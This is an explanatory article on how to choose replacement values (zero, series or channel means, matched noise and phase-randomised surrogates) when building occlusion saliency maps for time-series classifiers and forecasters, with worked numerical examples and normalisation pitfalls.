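# Choosing replacement values for time-series saliency maps: zero, mean and matched noise

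## What an occlusion map measures and why it needs a replacement value

An occlusion map is a type of saliency map, which scores each part of an input by its importance to a particular output of a machine-learning model. To make one, an analyst replaces a small part of the input, reruns the model and records how much the output changes, then restores that part and repeats the process with the next. Larger changes indicate more important parts. This method doesn't require access to the inside of the model, but it does require a value to put in place of the original. For time series, the usual choices are zero, an average, or random noise that resembles the signal, and the choice can change which parts appear important.

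### Time series, classifiers and forecasters

A time series is a list of measurements in time order. Each moment of measurement is a time step, and each measured quantity is a channel. For example, recording a hospital patient's heart rate and blood pressure once a minute for an hour gives 60 time steps and two channels.

The two relevant kinds of model are classifiers and forecasters. A classifier assigns a whole series to one of several classes, such as normal or abnormal heart rhythm, usually by giving a probability for each. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard setup, in which the model takes a table of time steps by features and outputs a class label, and a saliency map gives every time step a score. A forecaster takes a recent stretch of the series and predicts the values that follow. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting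 Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses forecasters that take in 96 time steps and predict the next 96 to 720.

Most such models take inputs of one fixed length, so practitioners cut long recordings into equal segments. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) notes that this lets standard classifiers work on continuous data. If the final segment is too short, practitioners pad it. The protocol in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) repeats the last value until the segment is full.

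### From photographs to signals

Occlusion began with images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier had located the object in a picture or had relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top prediction became "tennis ball".

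The grey patch was already a replacement value. Zeiler and Fergus had subtracted the average training image from every input, so a mid-grey patch would have reached the network as numbers near zero. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a 2014 extension that used patches of random pixels instead, because a uniform square might itself introduce a new feature for the network to detect.

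Suresh, Hunt and colleagues applied the idea to intensive-care records in *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks* (2017). They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time, to predict the start or end of treatments such as mechanical ventilation from six hours of patient data. They overwrote one variable at a time with random numbers between 0 and 1 and measured how much predictive performance fell. For predictions of coming off a ventilator, the loss reached 0.30 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This method ranked variables across many patients but did not show which time steps mattered. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues used the version discussed here in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). It overwrites contiguous regions of a single series and scores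 each region by the difference in output.

### Making the map

The analyst first chooses a window, meaning the run of consecutive time steps, in one or more channels, to overwrite at once. The second choice is the stride, the number of time steps by which the window moves between one run and the next. Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, then proceeds as follows:

1. It places the window at the start of the series and writes the replacement values into it.
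2. It runs the model on the altered series and subtracts the new output from the original one. The difference is the drop.
3. It returns to the original series, moves the window along by the stride and repeats, until the windows have covered everything. If the last window would run past the end, the library cuts it short.
4. Where windows overlap, it gives each time step the average of the drops from all the windows that contained it.

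The stride defaults to 1 and cannot exceed the window length, because a longer stride would leave some time steps untested. The replacement value defaults to zero, so users who don't set one are still using a replacement scheme.

Occluding a series of T time steps with a window of length w and stride s takes (T − w)/s + 1 reruns of the model, rounding the fraction up. For 500 time steps and a window of 25, that is 96 reruns with a stride of 5 and 476 with a stride of 1.

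In an invented example, a classifier gives a 12-step series a probability of 0.90 for its predicted class, and the analyst uses a window of 4 steps and a stride of 2.

| Time steps overwritten | Output after overwriting | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 3–6 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 5–8 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 7–10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 9–12 | 0.94 | −0.04 |

Steps 7 and 8 lie in two windows, with drops of 0.46 and 0.30, so they score the average, 0.38, which is the highest in the map. Steps 5 and 6 score only 0.28, although they belong to the window with the largest single drop. Averaging smooths the map this way everywhere except at the two ends, where only one window covers each of the outermost steps. The unaveraged drops are worth keeping alongside the finished map.

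Window length matters at least as much as stride. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, occluded the same photograph with patches of several sizes and found that only the larger patches produced maps that highlighted the main subject. The same trade-off applies to a heartbeat recording. A window much shorter than a beat may leave enough of the beat intact for the classifier's output to barely change, while a window several beats long cannot show which beat affected the output.

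With several channels, the analyst must also decide whether to overwrite them together or separately. Zheng and colleagues overwrote them separately, in blocks of 12 time steps to match the units in which their model processed its input. This gave 56 blocks for 96 time steps and 7 channels of electricity-transformer data.

### The drop and its sign

In symbols, for a series x, a window W and replacement values r,

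drop(W) = f(x) − f(x with W replaced by r)

where f is the model's output as a single number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the same definition for a patch of features in any kind of input.

For a classifier, f is normally the probability of one class, or the raw score from which the model computes that probability. A forecaster outputs many numbers, so the analyst has to choose how to condense them into one value. Zheng and colleagues recorded the squared change in the forecast. *PAX-TS* (2025), a related method that perturbs a forecaster's input, tracks chosen properties of the forecast, such as its mean, maximum or trend. These measures can disagree, because occluding a window may change the height of tomorrow's predicted peak but leave tomorrow's predicted average almost unchanged.

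A positive drop means that the window's original contents supported the output, compared with r. If the drop is negative, replacing them with r raised the output, as in the last row of the table. Ancona and colleagues found that inputs contain such opposing evidence, and that occluding it raised the target output in their tests on handwritten digits.

Many methods nevertheless discard the sign. Zhang and colleagues take absolute values when they turn segment scores into a map, and *ShapeX* (2025) describes the change in output as a norm, which is never negative. Squaring also removes the sign. This may do no harm if the map only needs to show where the model is sensitive, but it loses too much information for comparing replacement schemes, because a window with a drop of 0.3 under one scheme and −0.3 under another would look identical in the two maps.

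### Important compared with what?

The drop depends on both r and the window. If the window already contains the replacement values, overwriting it changes nothing and the drop is zero, however heavily the model relies on it. A small drop can therefore mean either that the model makes little use of the window or that the window was already close to r.

Ancona and colleagues describe a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Replacing each investment in turn with zero lowers the prediction by $105,000 and $10,000, so the first matters far more. If we extend the example so that the average investor puts in $98,000 and $400, replacing each investment with its average lowers the prediction by $2,100 and $6,000, and the order reverses. Both results are correct,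 because the first compares the person with somebody who invested nothing and the second with a typical investor.

Gradient methods measure how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each input value. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied them to image classifiers. In the investment example, the gradients are 1.05 and 10 whatever the amounts, so the second investment always ranks higher. A plain gradient needs no replacement value and is much faster to compute than an occlusion map, but it requires access to the model's derivatives and describes the model's behaviour only very close to the actual input. Occlusion measures the full effect of substituting the replacement value.

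Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions and that a heatmap should come with a statement of them. For occlusion, the replacement scheme is the first thing to state.

### Why not leave the window empty?

Most models cannot take a series with the window left out. A network built for 500 time steps will often not run on 475, and a marker for "no value" carries through the arithmetic and makes the output undefined. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs accept shorter series, but cutting out 25 steps and joining the ends moves everything after the cut 25 steps earlier, which changes the signal's timing as well as its content.

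Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed in *Explaining by Removing* that three choices define each of 26 explanation methods that simulate removing inputs: how to remove them, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results. They classify the original form of occlusion as replacing inputs with zeros, measuring the prediction, and removing one part at a time. Other methods in their survey avoid replacement values by training a separate model for each set of missing inputs. But the 96 windows in the earlier example would require 96 new models, and the map would describe differences among those models instead of the behaviour of the one in use. Most models are not designed to accept gaps, so overwriting is the practical option for them.

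The notation sometimes hides the replacement value. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) writes occlusion as multiplying the input by a mask of ones and zeros, which implicitly sets the replacement value to zero. *ShapeX* uses a more general formula, M·x + (1 − M)·B, in which the mask M selects what to keep and B supplies the rest. B is hard to choose for time series. *Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (2023) observes that a value carrying no information is hard to find because the data often have no fixed bounds.

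### Z-normalisation

The meaning of a replacement value depends on the scale of the data, and most pipelines rescale the data first. Z-normalisation subtracts the mean from every value and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the series a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Heart rates of 60, 70 and 80 beats per minute become roughly −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A replacement value of zero then represents the mean of 70 beats per minute, whereas in the original data it would represent a stopped heart.

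The mean may come from the series itself or from the training set, and pipelines can use both. Zheng and colleagues standardised each channel with training-set statistics, and their model then normalised each input again by that input's own mean and standard deviation. The choice of mean changes what a zero stands for. If a patient's heart rate stays near 90 and the training average is 70, a zero stands for 90 with the patient's own statistics, but with training-set statistics it stands for 70, a value this patient may never show.

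The order of replacement and normalisation also matters. If the analyst replaces the 80 with a raw zero and then normalises, the mean falls to 43.3, the standard deviation rises to 30.9, and the untouched reading of 60 moves from −1.22 to 0.54. The drop then reflects changes outside the window. To prevent this, Zheng and colleagues kept the mean and standard deviation at their original values when they deleted parts of an input.

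### Out-of-distribution inputs

An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the inputs the model was trained on. For example, suppose a classifier was trained on ordinary heart recordings. Overwriting half a second of a recording with a constant creates a flat stretch with an abrupt step at each edge. Each value may be unremarkable on its own, but the training recordings may contain nothing like this pattern.

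This makes the drop hard to interpret, since it may reflect the loss of the heartbeat, the addition of an unusual flat stretch, or both, and the formula does not separate the two effects. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) describes this as a critical flaw of perturbation methods in general. *TIMING* (2025) makes the same objection to integrated gradients, a technique that averages gradients while scaling the whole series down towards a baseline such as zero.

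Ismail and colleagues could avoid this difficulty because they generated their own data and could draw replacement values from the same process. Nobody knows the exact process that produced a real recording, so every replacement scheme is to some degree a guess at it.

### Two uses of a replacement

Analysts also use replacement values to test a finished map. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, a deletion test, in which the analyst overwrites time steps in order of the importance the map assigns them and tracks the model's output. The map can come from any method, including gradients.

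When making an occlusion map, the analyst restores each window before overwriting the next, so the model always receives most of the original series. In a deletion test, the overwritten steps accumulate, and if the test runs to the end, only replacement values remain. A choice of r that looks harmless in a window of 25 steps may therefore produce a very odd series across 400.

A study can use one replacement scheme to make the map and another to test it, so a reader needs to know both. Using the same scheme for both can favour the map, because it already ranks the time steps by their response to the substitution that the test applies. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged a similar advantage when they scored Dynamask, a method that searches for the best mask by optimisation. They let it use the test's replacement values during the search and called this "the most favorable setting".

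## Replacing with zero or with a mean

Zero-masking replaces every value in the window with zero, and mean substitution replaces them with an average. Both take about one line of code and give the same map on every run. However, mean substitution requires choosing among several averages, and what a zero represents depends on the data.

Zero is a more common replacement than a mean. The survey *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) reports that the developers of ConvTimeNet, a convolutional network for classifying time series, zeroed windows one-tenth as long as the series. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) describes an all-zero series as the default in most explanation frameworks.

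### Which mean?

The table gives each scheme's replacement value at step t of one channel. T is the series length, L is the window length, and N is the number of training series.

| Scheme | Value written at step t | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-masking | 0 | Data in which zero is an ordinary value, or in which "off" or "absent" is the intended comparison |
| Series mean | (1/T) Σ xⱼ, over all steps of this series | Signals that vary around a steady level of their own |
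| Window mean | (1/L) Σ xⱼ, over the steps in the window | Testing whether the shape inside the window matters while keeping its level |
| Channel mean | (1/NT) Σ xⱼ, over all steps of all training series | Signals whose overall level may itself affect the output |
| Time-step mean | (1/N) Σ xₜ, over all training series at step t only | Series aligned to a common event, such as heartbeats cut at the same point in the beat |

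Mean replacement should use each channel's own mean. Averaging a systolic blood pressure of 120 mmHg with a body temperature of 37 °C gives 78.5, which would be a dangerously low blood pressure and an impossible body temperature.

The names of these schemes vary between papers and are easy to confuse. Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (*timeXplain*, 2020) and Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, 2024) call the channel mean "global" and the time-step mean "local". "Local" here refers to a position in the series, not to the neighbourhood of the window. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (*A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, 2025) call the window mean "SubsequenceMean". Baer and colleagues use the similar name "SubMean" for a trailing average, which gives each step the average of the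 tenth of the series that ends there. This produces a smoothed and slightly delayed copy of the signal instead of a constant.

Replacing values with the channel mean can show that a steady level matters, whereas the series mean hides it. Suppose a classifier predicts illness in the earlier patient because their heart rate stays near 90 throughout, against a training average of 70. Writing the series mean into any window leaves the rate near 90, so the classifier's score barely drops. Writing in the channel mean lowers that window to 70, which can reveal that the classifier responds to the high rate.

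The time-step mean works only if each step number refers to the same stage of the process in every series. For example, averaging aligned heartbeats gives a typical heartbeat, but if the series start at random points in the heartbeat, the peaks fall at different steps and average out to a nearly flat line close to the channel mean.

Averages over the training set are also weighted towards the most common class. If 90% of the training heartbeats are normal, the time-step mean is nearly a normal heartbeat, and overwriting part of a normal heartbeat with it changes very little. Mujkanovic and colleagues address this by computing a separate replacement for each class, making a map with each one, and averaging the maps.

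### When zero and the mean are the same number

If the pipeline z-normalises each series with its own mean and standard deviation, the mean of each normalised series is zero. Replacing values with zero or with the series mean then produces identical inputs and identical maps, so agreement between the maps is not evidence that they are robust.

Replacing with zero and replacing with the series mean are the same method when the mean is zero. Baer and colleagues note that series in the UCR archive, a standard collection for time series classification, have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Šimić and colleagues tested 23 replacement methods, including zero and the series mean, on five UCR datasets. Both methods scored 0.4008 for one type of network on recordings of engine noise. On a noisier engine dataset, both scored 0.5027 with a standard deviation of 0.0576. The comparison therefore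 contains only 22 distinct methods on these data. Šimić and colleagues recommend both constants as defaults for deletion tests, which amounts to recommending one method when the series are normalised.

*Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) standardised its data and occluded points with zero "as this is the mean of the data". If the analyst standardises with training-set statistics, zero is the channel's mean across the training set, not the mean of the individual series. Zero also differs from the series mean if the analyst normalises a long recording before cutting it into segments, since each segment has its own average. If the data are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, zero is the lowest value in the data.

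When zero and the mean differ, they can produce almost unrelated maps. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) compared zero with each sample's own mean for neural networks that simulate physical systems. The maps used Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of kept and replaced regions. The median correlation between the two maps was −0.24 for fluid flowing through a porous material and −0.02 for a chemical spreading through one, where 1 would mean the same pattern. Yet both kinds of map scored about equally well on faithfulness when judged against their own baselines, because each accurately described the effect of a different replacement. These results come from spatial fields and a different attribution method, so the figures don't carry over to occlusion maps of time series, but a linear model shows how the same disagreement can arise there.

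### The difference in a linear model

Suppose the model multiplies each time step by a fixed weight and adds the results:

f(x) = b + Σ wₜxₜ

Here wₜ is the weight of step t and b is a constant. Overwriting the window W changes only the terms inside it, and b cancels, so

drop(W) = Σ wₜ(xₜ − rₜ), summed over the steps in W.

With zero-masking, every rₜ is 0 and the drop is Σ wₜxₜ. With the series mean m, it is Σ wₜxₜ − m Σ wₜ. Subtracting the second from the first gives

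drop with zero − drop with mean = m Σ wₜ.

The two maps therefore differ by the mean times the window's summed weights. If the mean is zero, the maps are identical. If the summed weights are the same in every window, all the drops shift by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Otherwise the ranking can change.

The following invented series has eight steps, a mean of 10 and four windows that do not overlap.

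| Window | Values | Weights | Drop with zero | Drop with series mean | Drop with window mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 3, 3 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 14, 14 | 1, 1 | 28 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 6, 6 | 1, 1 | 12 | −8 | 0 |
| D | 12, 8 | 1, −1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Window A has the largest weights and ranks first under zero-masking, but it has no importance under either kind of mean because its values already equal both. Window C's importance changes sign when the mean is used instead of zero, because its values are above zero but below the mean. The weights in window D cancel, so the model's output depends only on the difference between the two steps, and replacing them with any constant gives the same drop. Only D has any importance under the window mean, because this replacement removes variation within a window but keeps its level.

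The formula multiplies how strongly the model uses a step by how far that step is from the replacement value. The product can therefore be small because the model barely uses the step or because the step is close to the replacement value. Sarpong and Commey make this point about images, where a zero baseline does not separate "important to the model" from "not equal to zero". They discuss integrated gradients, which gives the same product, wₜ(xₜ − rₜ), for a single step of a linear model.

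*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a nonlinear case by applying integrated gradients to forecasts of the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection whose state circles around two lobes. With the system's long-run average as the baseline, importance was roughly symmetric between the lobes. When the baseline was a state at the far edge of the left lobe, importance was almost zero for nearby states and grew towards the right lobe. The paper concludes that an "important" variable may simply be the one furthest from the baseline.

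Replacing values with zero or a mean is a particular problem when a model relies on something being absent. Mujkanovic and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguishes an actor drawing a gun from one only pointing. It relied mostly on the absence of a dip in the signal when the actor lowered their arm. Overwriting that stretch with a constant near its existing level would leave the dip absent, so the classifier's score would barely drop. Similarly, the pause from a missed heartbeat may decide a classification, but the map will leave it blank if the signal there is already near the replacement value.

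Computing the map with two different constants can help separate the two factors. In the linear case, dividing the difference between the maps by the difference between the constants gives each window's summed weights. For window A, this is (60 − 0)/10 = 6. In a deep network, the result is only a rough guide, because the effect of a change depends on its size and on the rest of the input.

### When the constant means something

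A constant is a neutral replacement only if the model treats it as one. In readings from an electricity meter, zero means the appliance is off. In a heart recording, a flat line may mean a detached electrode or a heart that has stopped. A model trained on such data can learn to respond to these events, and zero-masking then adds a false one to the input.

Zeros may also come from data preparation. Nguyen and colleagues note that series are commonly padded with zeros to make them equal in length. In padded training data, a long run of zeros at the end of a series means that the recording is over. Zero-masking the last window therefore makes a full-length recording look like a short one, while the same zeros in the middle match nothing in training. Some pipelines also write zero wherever a reading is missing. In hospital data, a missing reading can be informative, since staff may skip a test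 because a patient seems well. In these cases, the drop reflects both the loss of the original values and the model's response to what zeros meant in training.

Replacing values with zero sometimes gives the comparison the analyst wants. Setting an appliance's power readings to zero, for example, measures how the output would change if the appliance had been off. *OperatorSHAP* treats zero as suitable for some physical fields but not others. Zero temperature in its heat equation represents no heat, but zero permeability in a porous material blocks the flow. The paper recommends a mean wherever zero is not a permissible value.

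*Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) uses three baselines for data from several pressure sensors, again with integrated gradients. The differences between them show what each can reveal:

- An all-zero baseline represents ambient pressure, so the map covers everything that differs from it.
- A baseline that replaces each channel with its own mean keeps the relative levels of the sensors. Only the variation over time differs from the original, and only that variation can receive importance.
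- A baseline that subtracts each channel's mean keeps the variation over time and removes the levels, so importance can only go to the levels.

An analyst can write the last of these into a window in the same way, although it is not a constant. Comparing it with the channel-mean version would show whether a classifier relies on the level of a sensor's readings or on how they change.

Means can be unrealistic too. Suppose a heater draws 2,000 watts for a tenth of the day and nothing for the rest. Its mean is 200 watts, a value that never occurs. Its median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is zero, which does occur. A few extreme readings also affect the median less than the mean. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) include the training-set median of each variable among their replacements for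 intensive-care data, but they prefer the patient's nearest observed value because they consider it more realistic.

Baer and colleagues suggest that a classifier may also associate a constant with one class. Overwriting a window with that constant can then strengthen a prediction of that class.

### Edges and flat stretches

Replacing a stretch of a series with a constant creates a jump at each edge, equal to the difference between the constant and the neighbouring value. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that zeros can cause large jumps when the neighbouring values are far from zero, and suggest using an average to reduce them.

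Suppose a fault detector outputs the largest change between neighbouring readings. For temperatures of 70, 71, 73, 72 and 70, the output is 2. Overwriting the third reading with zero creates a jump of 72, so the drop in output is 2 − 72 = −70, which comes entirely from the edges the zero introduced. Overwriting it with the series mean of 71.2 leaves the output at 2, so the drop is zero.

Replacing a window with the mean helps less when the window begins or ends on a peak. If a z-normalised heart recording reaches 4 at the step just before the window, replacing the window with the mean, which is zero, still creates a jump of 4. Moving the window by a few steps can remove the jump. If a small shift changes the drop sharply, the cause may be the jump at the edge rather than the content of the window.

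Replacing a window with a constant removes all variation inside it. A vibration sensor on a running machine produces rapid fluctuations around a stable average, so a constant stretch looks like the machine has stopped. The series mean has this problem as much as zero does. If the two constants give the same map, the analyst can rule out some effects of the level but not an effect of the flatness. The time-step mean varies within the window, but averaging over many series usually makes it smoother than any real series.

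### The trap of normalising after masking

The order of steps in the pipeline can cancel the replacement altogether. Take the series (0, 0, 0, 4), in which the only feature is the spike at the end. Its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is √3, or about 1.73. Z-normalising it gives

(−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73).

Now suppose the analyst replaces the last value with the series mean, giving (0, 0, 0, 1), and the pipeline normalises afterwards. The new mean is 0.25 and the new standard deviation is about 0.43. The result is

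(−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73).

The model receives the same input as before, so the drop is zero, even if the output depends entirely on the spike. Z-normalisation cancels any shift of the whole series and any scaling by a positive factor, and (0, 0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0, 4) scaled by a quarter. Replacing the 4 with 0.01 or 4,000 would have given the same result, but any negative value would have turned the spike upside down.

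Zero-masking fails differently, because the series becomes (0, 0, 0, 0) and its standard deviation is zero. Normalising it then means dividing zero by zero. The output may be undefined, or a row of zeros if the code adds a small number to the denominator to avoid the error, and neither is a sound measure of the spike's importance.

Real series rarely cancel so exactly, but the distortion remains. In (1, −1, 1, −1, 10), the first four values swing by 2, which is 0.49 standard deviations. Replacing the 10 with the series mean of 2 reduces the standard deviation from 4.10 to 1.20, so after normalisation the same swing is 1.67 standard deviations, more than three times as large. The replaced value is still 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean. The resulting drop therefore reflects both incomplete removal of the spike and magnification of the other values.

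This can happen even if the analyst masks the data after preprocessing, because some models normalise each input internally. Nguyen and colleagues list normalisation inside the classifier among the properties that affect how a model responds to replaced values.

### Order of operations and checks

The following order avoids the trap:

1. Normalise the original series exactly as in training, and store the mean and standard deviation.
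2. Write the replacement into the normalised series. To represent a value v in the original units, write (v − mean) / standard deviation.
3. Run the model without normalising again. If it normalises internally, hold its mean and standard deviation at their values for the original series, as Zheng and colleagues did.

With the statistics fixed, replacing the spike in (0, 0, 0, 4) with the mean gives (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 0), and replacing it with a raw zero gives −0.58 at all four steps. Both replacements now remove the spike and leave the other three values unchanged.

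The second step also establishes whether "zero" means zero in the original units or zero after normalisation, which the term "zero-masking" alone doesn't specify. For the earlier heart rates of 60, 70 and 80, a zero in the original units becomes about −8.6 after normalisation, far outside the normal range.

If the model normalises internally, fixing the statistics means the analyst is no longer testing the system exactly as it runs in use. If a sensor reported the mean for a few seconds, the deployed system would recompute its statistics and the whole input would shift. To predict the output in that case, the analyst should let the pipeline recompute the statistics, but the result will not measure the importance of the window alone.

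The analyst should check that the constant is a possible value in the original units. The analyst can also search the training data for flat runs as long as the window and note which classes contain them. Computing the series mean after preprocessing shows whether zero and the mean are different replacements. Plotting the distance between the original values and the constant next to the saliency map helps identify windows that score low only because their values were already close to the constant.

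Two quick checks can catch most of the remaining problems. First, the analyst overwrites one window and checks that the values outside it, after all normalisation, are identical to those from the original series. Second, the analyst gives the model a series made up entirely of the replacement value, with the normalisation statistics still fixed. If the model confidently assigns this series to one class, the replacement value is not neutral, and drops in that class's score will tend to understate the importance of the window's original contents.

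## Replacing with noise matched to the signal

Matched noise replaces the window with random values that share specified properties of the signal. This keeps some variation in the window, which any constant would flatten. The noise may match only the signal's mean and variance, or also the set of values it takes, or the way each step depends on earlier ones. Matching more properties makes the altered series more realistic but leaves more of the original information in the window, so the closest match is not always the best choice.

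### Matching the values

The table lists the main methods, roughly in increasing order of fidelity. N(a, b) means a draw from a normal distribution with mean a and variance b.

| Scheme | Value written at step t | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Series Gaussian | N(m, s²), using the mean and variance of this series | Level and spread of the series |
| Global Gaussian | N(μ, σ²), using all steps of all training series | Level and spread of the training set |
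| Local Gaussian | N(μₜ, σₜ²), using all training series at step t only | Typical value at each step and the spread around it |
| Shuffle | The value at a random step of this series | Full set of values in the series |
| Separate donors | The value at step t of a random training series, chosen afresh at every step | Full set of values at each step |
| Single donor | The value at step t of one random training series, kept for the whole window | Values at each step and the dependence between steps inside the window |
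| Autoregressive noise | A fixed fraction of the previous value plus fresh noise | Mean, variance and correlation between neighbouring steps |
| Phase-randomised surrogate | Step t of a random series with the signal's spectrum | Mean, variance and correlation at every distance in time |
| Iterative surrogate | Step t of a reordering of the signal's own values | Full set of values and, very nearly, the spectrum |

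Baer and colleagues use series Gaussian noise. Nguyen and colleagues use the global and local versions, which are the noisy counterparts of the channel mean and the time-step mean.

The variance in the global scheme includes differences between series as well as variation within each one. Suppose the patient whose heart rate stays near 90 varies by only 3 beats per minute, while the training set has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 12. Global Gaussian noise then replaces the patient's heart rate with values that are too low on average and four times as variable, and the drop reflects both changes.

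Normal distributions also produce impossible values. The heater in the earlier example has a mean of 200 watts and a standard deviation of 600, so 37% of draws from a matching normal distribution are negative. Drawing from real values avoids this. *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (Theiler, Eubank and colleagues, 1992) describes the simplest way to do so, shuffling the time order of the series.

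Replacement values can also come from other series. The benchmark by Ismail and colleagues included feature permutation, which shuffles a feature's values among the series in a batch. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, similarly replaces hidden features with the corresponding values from a background set of series, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) explains.

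Copying 25 consecutive steps from one donor patient gives a real stretch of heart rate, whereas taking each step from a different patient gives plausible heart rates in an implausible order. However, the copied stretch may itself contain evidence for a class. The drop then reflects the difference between the original and the donor values, so the mix of classes among the donors affects the map.

### Why the right mean and variance are not enough

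Neighbouring measurements usually resemble each other. In two of the seven processes that Ismail and colleagues used to generate test data, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, which gives neighbouring steps a correlation of 0.9. If the signal has variance σ², the variance of its step-to-step differences is

Var(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) = σ² + σ² − 2(0.9)σ² = 0.2σ².

Independent noise with the same variance has no correlation between steps, so the differences between its consecutive values have a variance of 2σ², ten times that of the signal's differences. The typical jump is therefore about 3.2 times too big. Shuffling the signal's own values has the same problem because it also removes the correlation.

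Consider a model that responds only to roughness: its output is the sum of the squared step-to-step differences in a 25-step window. With σ² = 1, and ignoring the two edges of the window, the 24 differences give these expected values:

| Contents of the window | Expected output | Expected drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original signal | 4.8 | – |
| Constant | 0 | 4.8 |
| Independent noise | 48 | −43.2 |
| Noise with a neighbour correlation of 0.9 | 4.8 | 0 |

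The three replacements give a positive drop, a large negative drop and no drop for the same model and window. The zero in the last row means that the model does as well with one stretch of this kind of signal as with another, not that it ignores the window.

Independent noise is also too steady when averaged over several steps. The mean of 25 independent values has a standard deviation of only 0.2σ, because the highs and lows largely cancel. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9, highs and lows last longer and the standard deviation of the mean is about 0.70σ. With independent noise, a model that smooths its input therefore receives something close to mean substitution, while a model that reacts to sudden changes receives many of them.

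### Matching the correlation between neighbours

Theiler and colleagues describe how to generate noise that keeps a series' correlations. To test whether a series contains nonlinear structure, they compared it with surrogates, which are random series that share chosen properties with the original. An analyst can adapt these methods to occlusion by generating a full-length surrogate and replacing the original values inside the window with the surrogate's values at the same time steps.

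The simplest recipe is an autoregressive process of order one, where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring steps, μ the mean and σ² the variance:

rₜ = μ(1 − ρ) + ρrₜ₋₁ + eₜ, with eₜ drawn from N(0, σ²(1 − ρ²)).

For ρ = 0.9 and σ² = 1, the fresh noise eₜ has variance 0.19. Drawing the first value from N(μ, σ²) gives every later value mean μ and variance σ² too.

With a positive ρ, the correlation in this process fades steadily with distance. Steps two apart correlate at 0.81 and steps ten apart at 0.35. But in a heart recording, each point resembles the corresponding point one beat later. Matching this kind of rhythm requires the spectrum.

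### Matching the spectrum with random phases

The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its size, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. The squared amplitudes form the power spectrum. Phase randomisation keeps the amplitudes and scrambles the phases:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the whole normalised series.
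2. Leave the zero-frequency term alone, since it holds the mean. Add a random angle between 0 and 2π to the phase of every other positive frequency, and subtract the same angle from the phase of the matching negative frequency. This symmetry makes the result a series of real numbers. If the series has an even number of steps, leave the highest frequency unchanged as well.
3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to obtain the surrogate.
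4. Copy the surrogate's values into the window and leave the rest of the original series as it was.

Randomising the phases turns a sine wave that completes a whole number of cycles into the same wave with a different starting point. It turns a single spike on a flat line into noise spread across the whole series, because a spike contains all frequencies in equal amounts and forms only where their peaks line up. A surrogate of a heart recording therefore fluctuates at the same frequencies as the original but has no recognisable beats.

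Matched noise is useful when a classifier recognises the shape of a beat, because the surrogate removes that shape without creating a flat stretch. It is misleading when a classifier detects engine faults from the pitch of a vibration. The surrogate preserves the pitch, so the drop in the classifier's score may be close to zero even in the windows it relies on.

The transform treats the last step of the series as if it were followed by the first, so a mismatch between the two ends adds high-frequency noise to the surrogate. Schreiber and Schmitz, in *Surrogate time series*, measure this mismatch as the squared difference between the first and last values, divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. In their example of 1,500 steps, it was only 0.45%, but it made the surrogate visibly more jagged. Cutting the series to 1,350 steps with matching ends removed the problem. An occlusion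 window needs only a short piece of noise, so losing some of the series at this stage does little harm.

Theiler and colleagues note that a nearly pure tone causes another difficulty unless it completes a whole number of cycles in the recording. Otherwise, the Fourier transform spreads the tone over several neighbouring frequencies. When their phases are randomised, these frequencies drift in and out of step and produce slow swings in strength that the original did not have.

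The method also assumes that the signal behaves the same way throughout. If a patient rests for half a recording and exercises for the other half, a surrogate of the whole recording mixes the two states. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) describes one remedy, which is to divide the signal into stationary segments and randomise each one separately. For occlusion, a surrogate of the segment around the window can serve as the noise.

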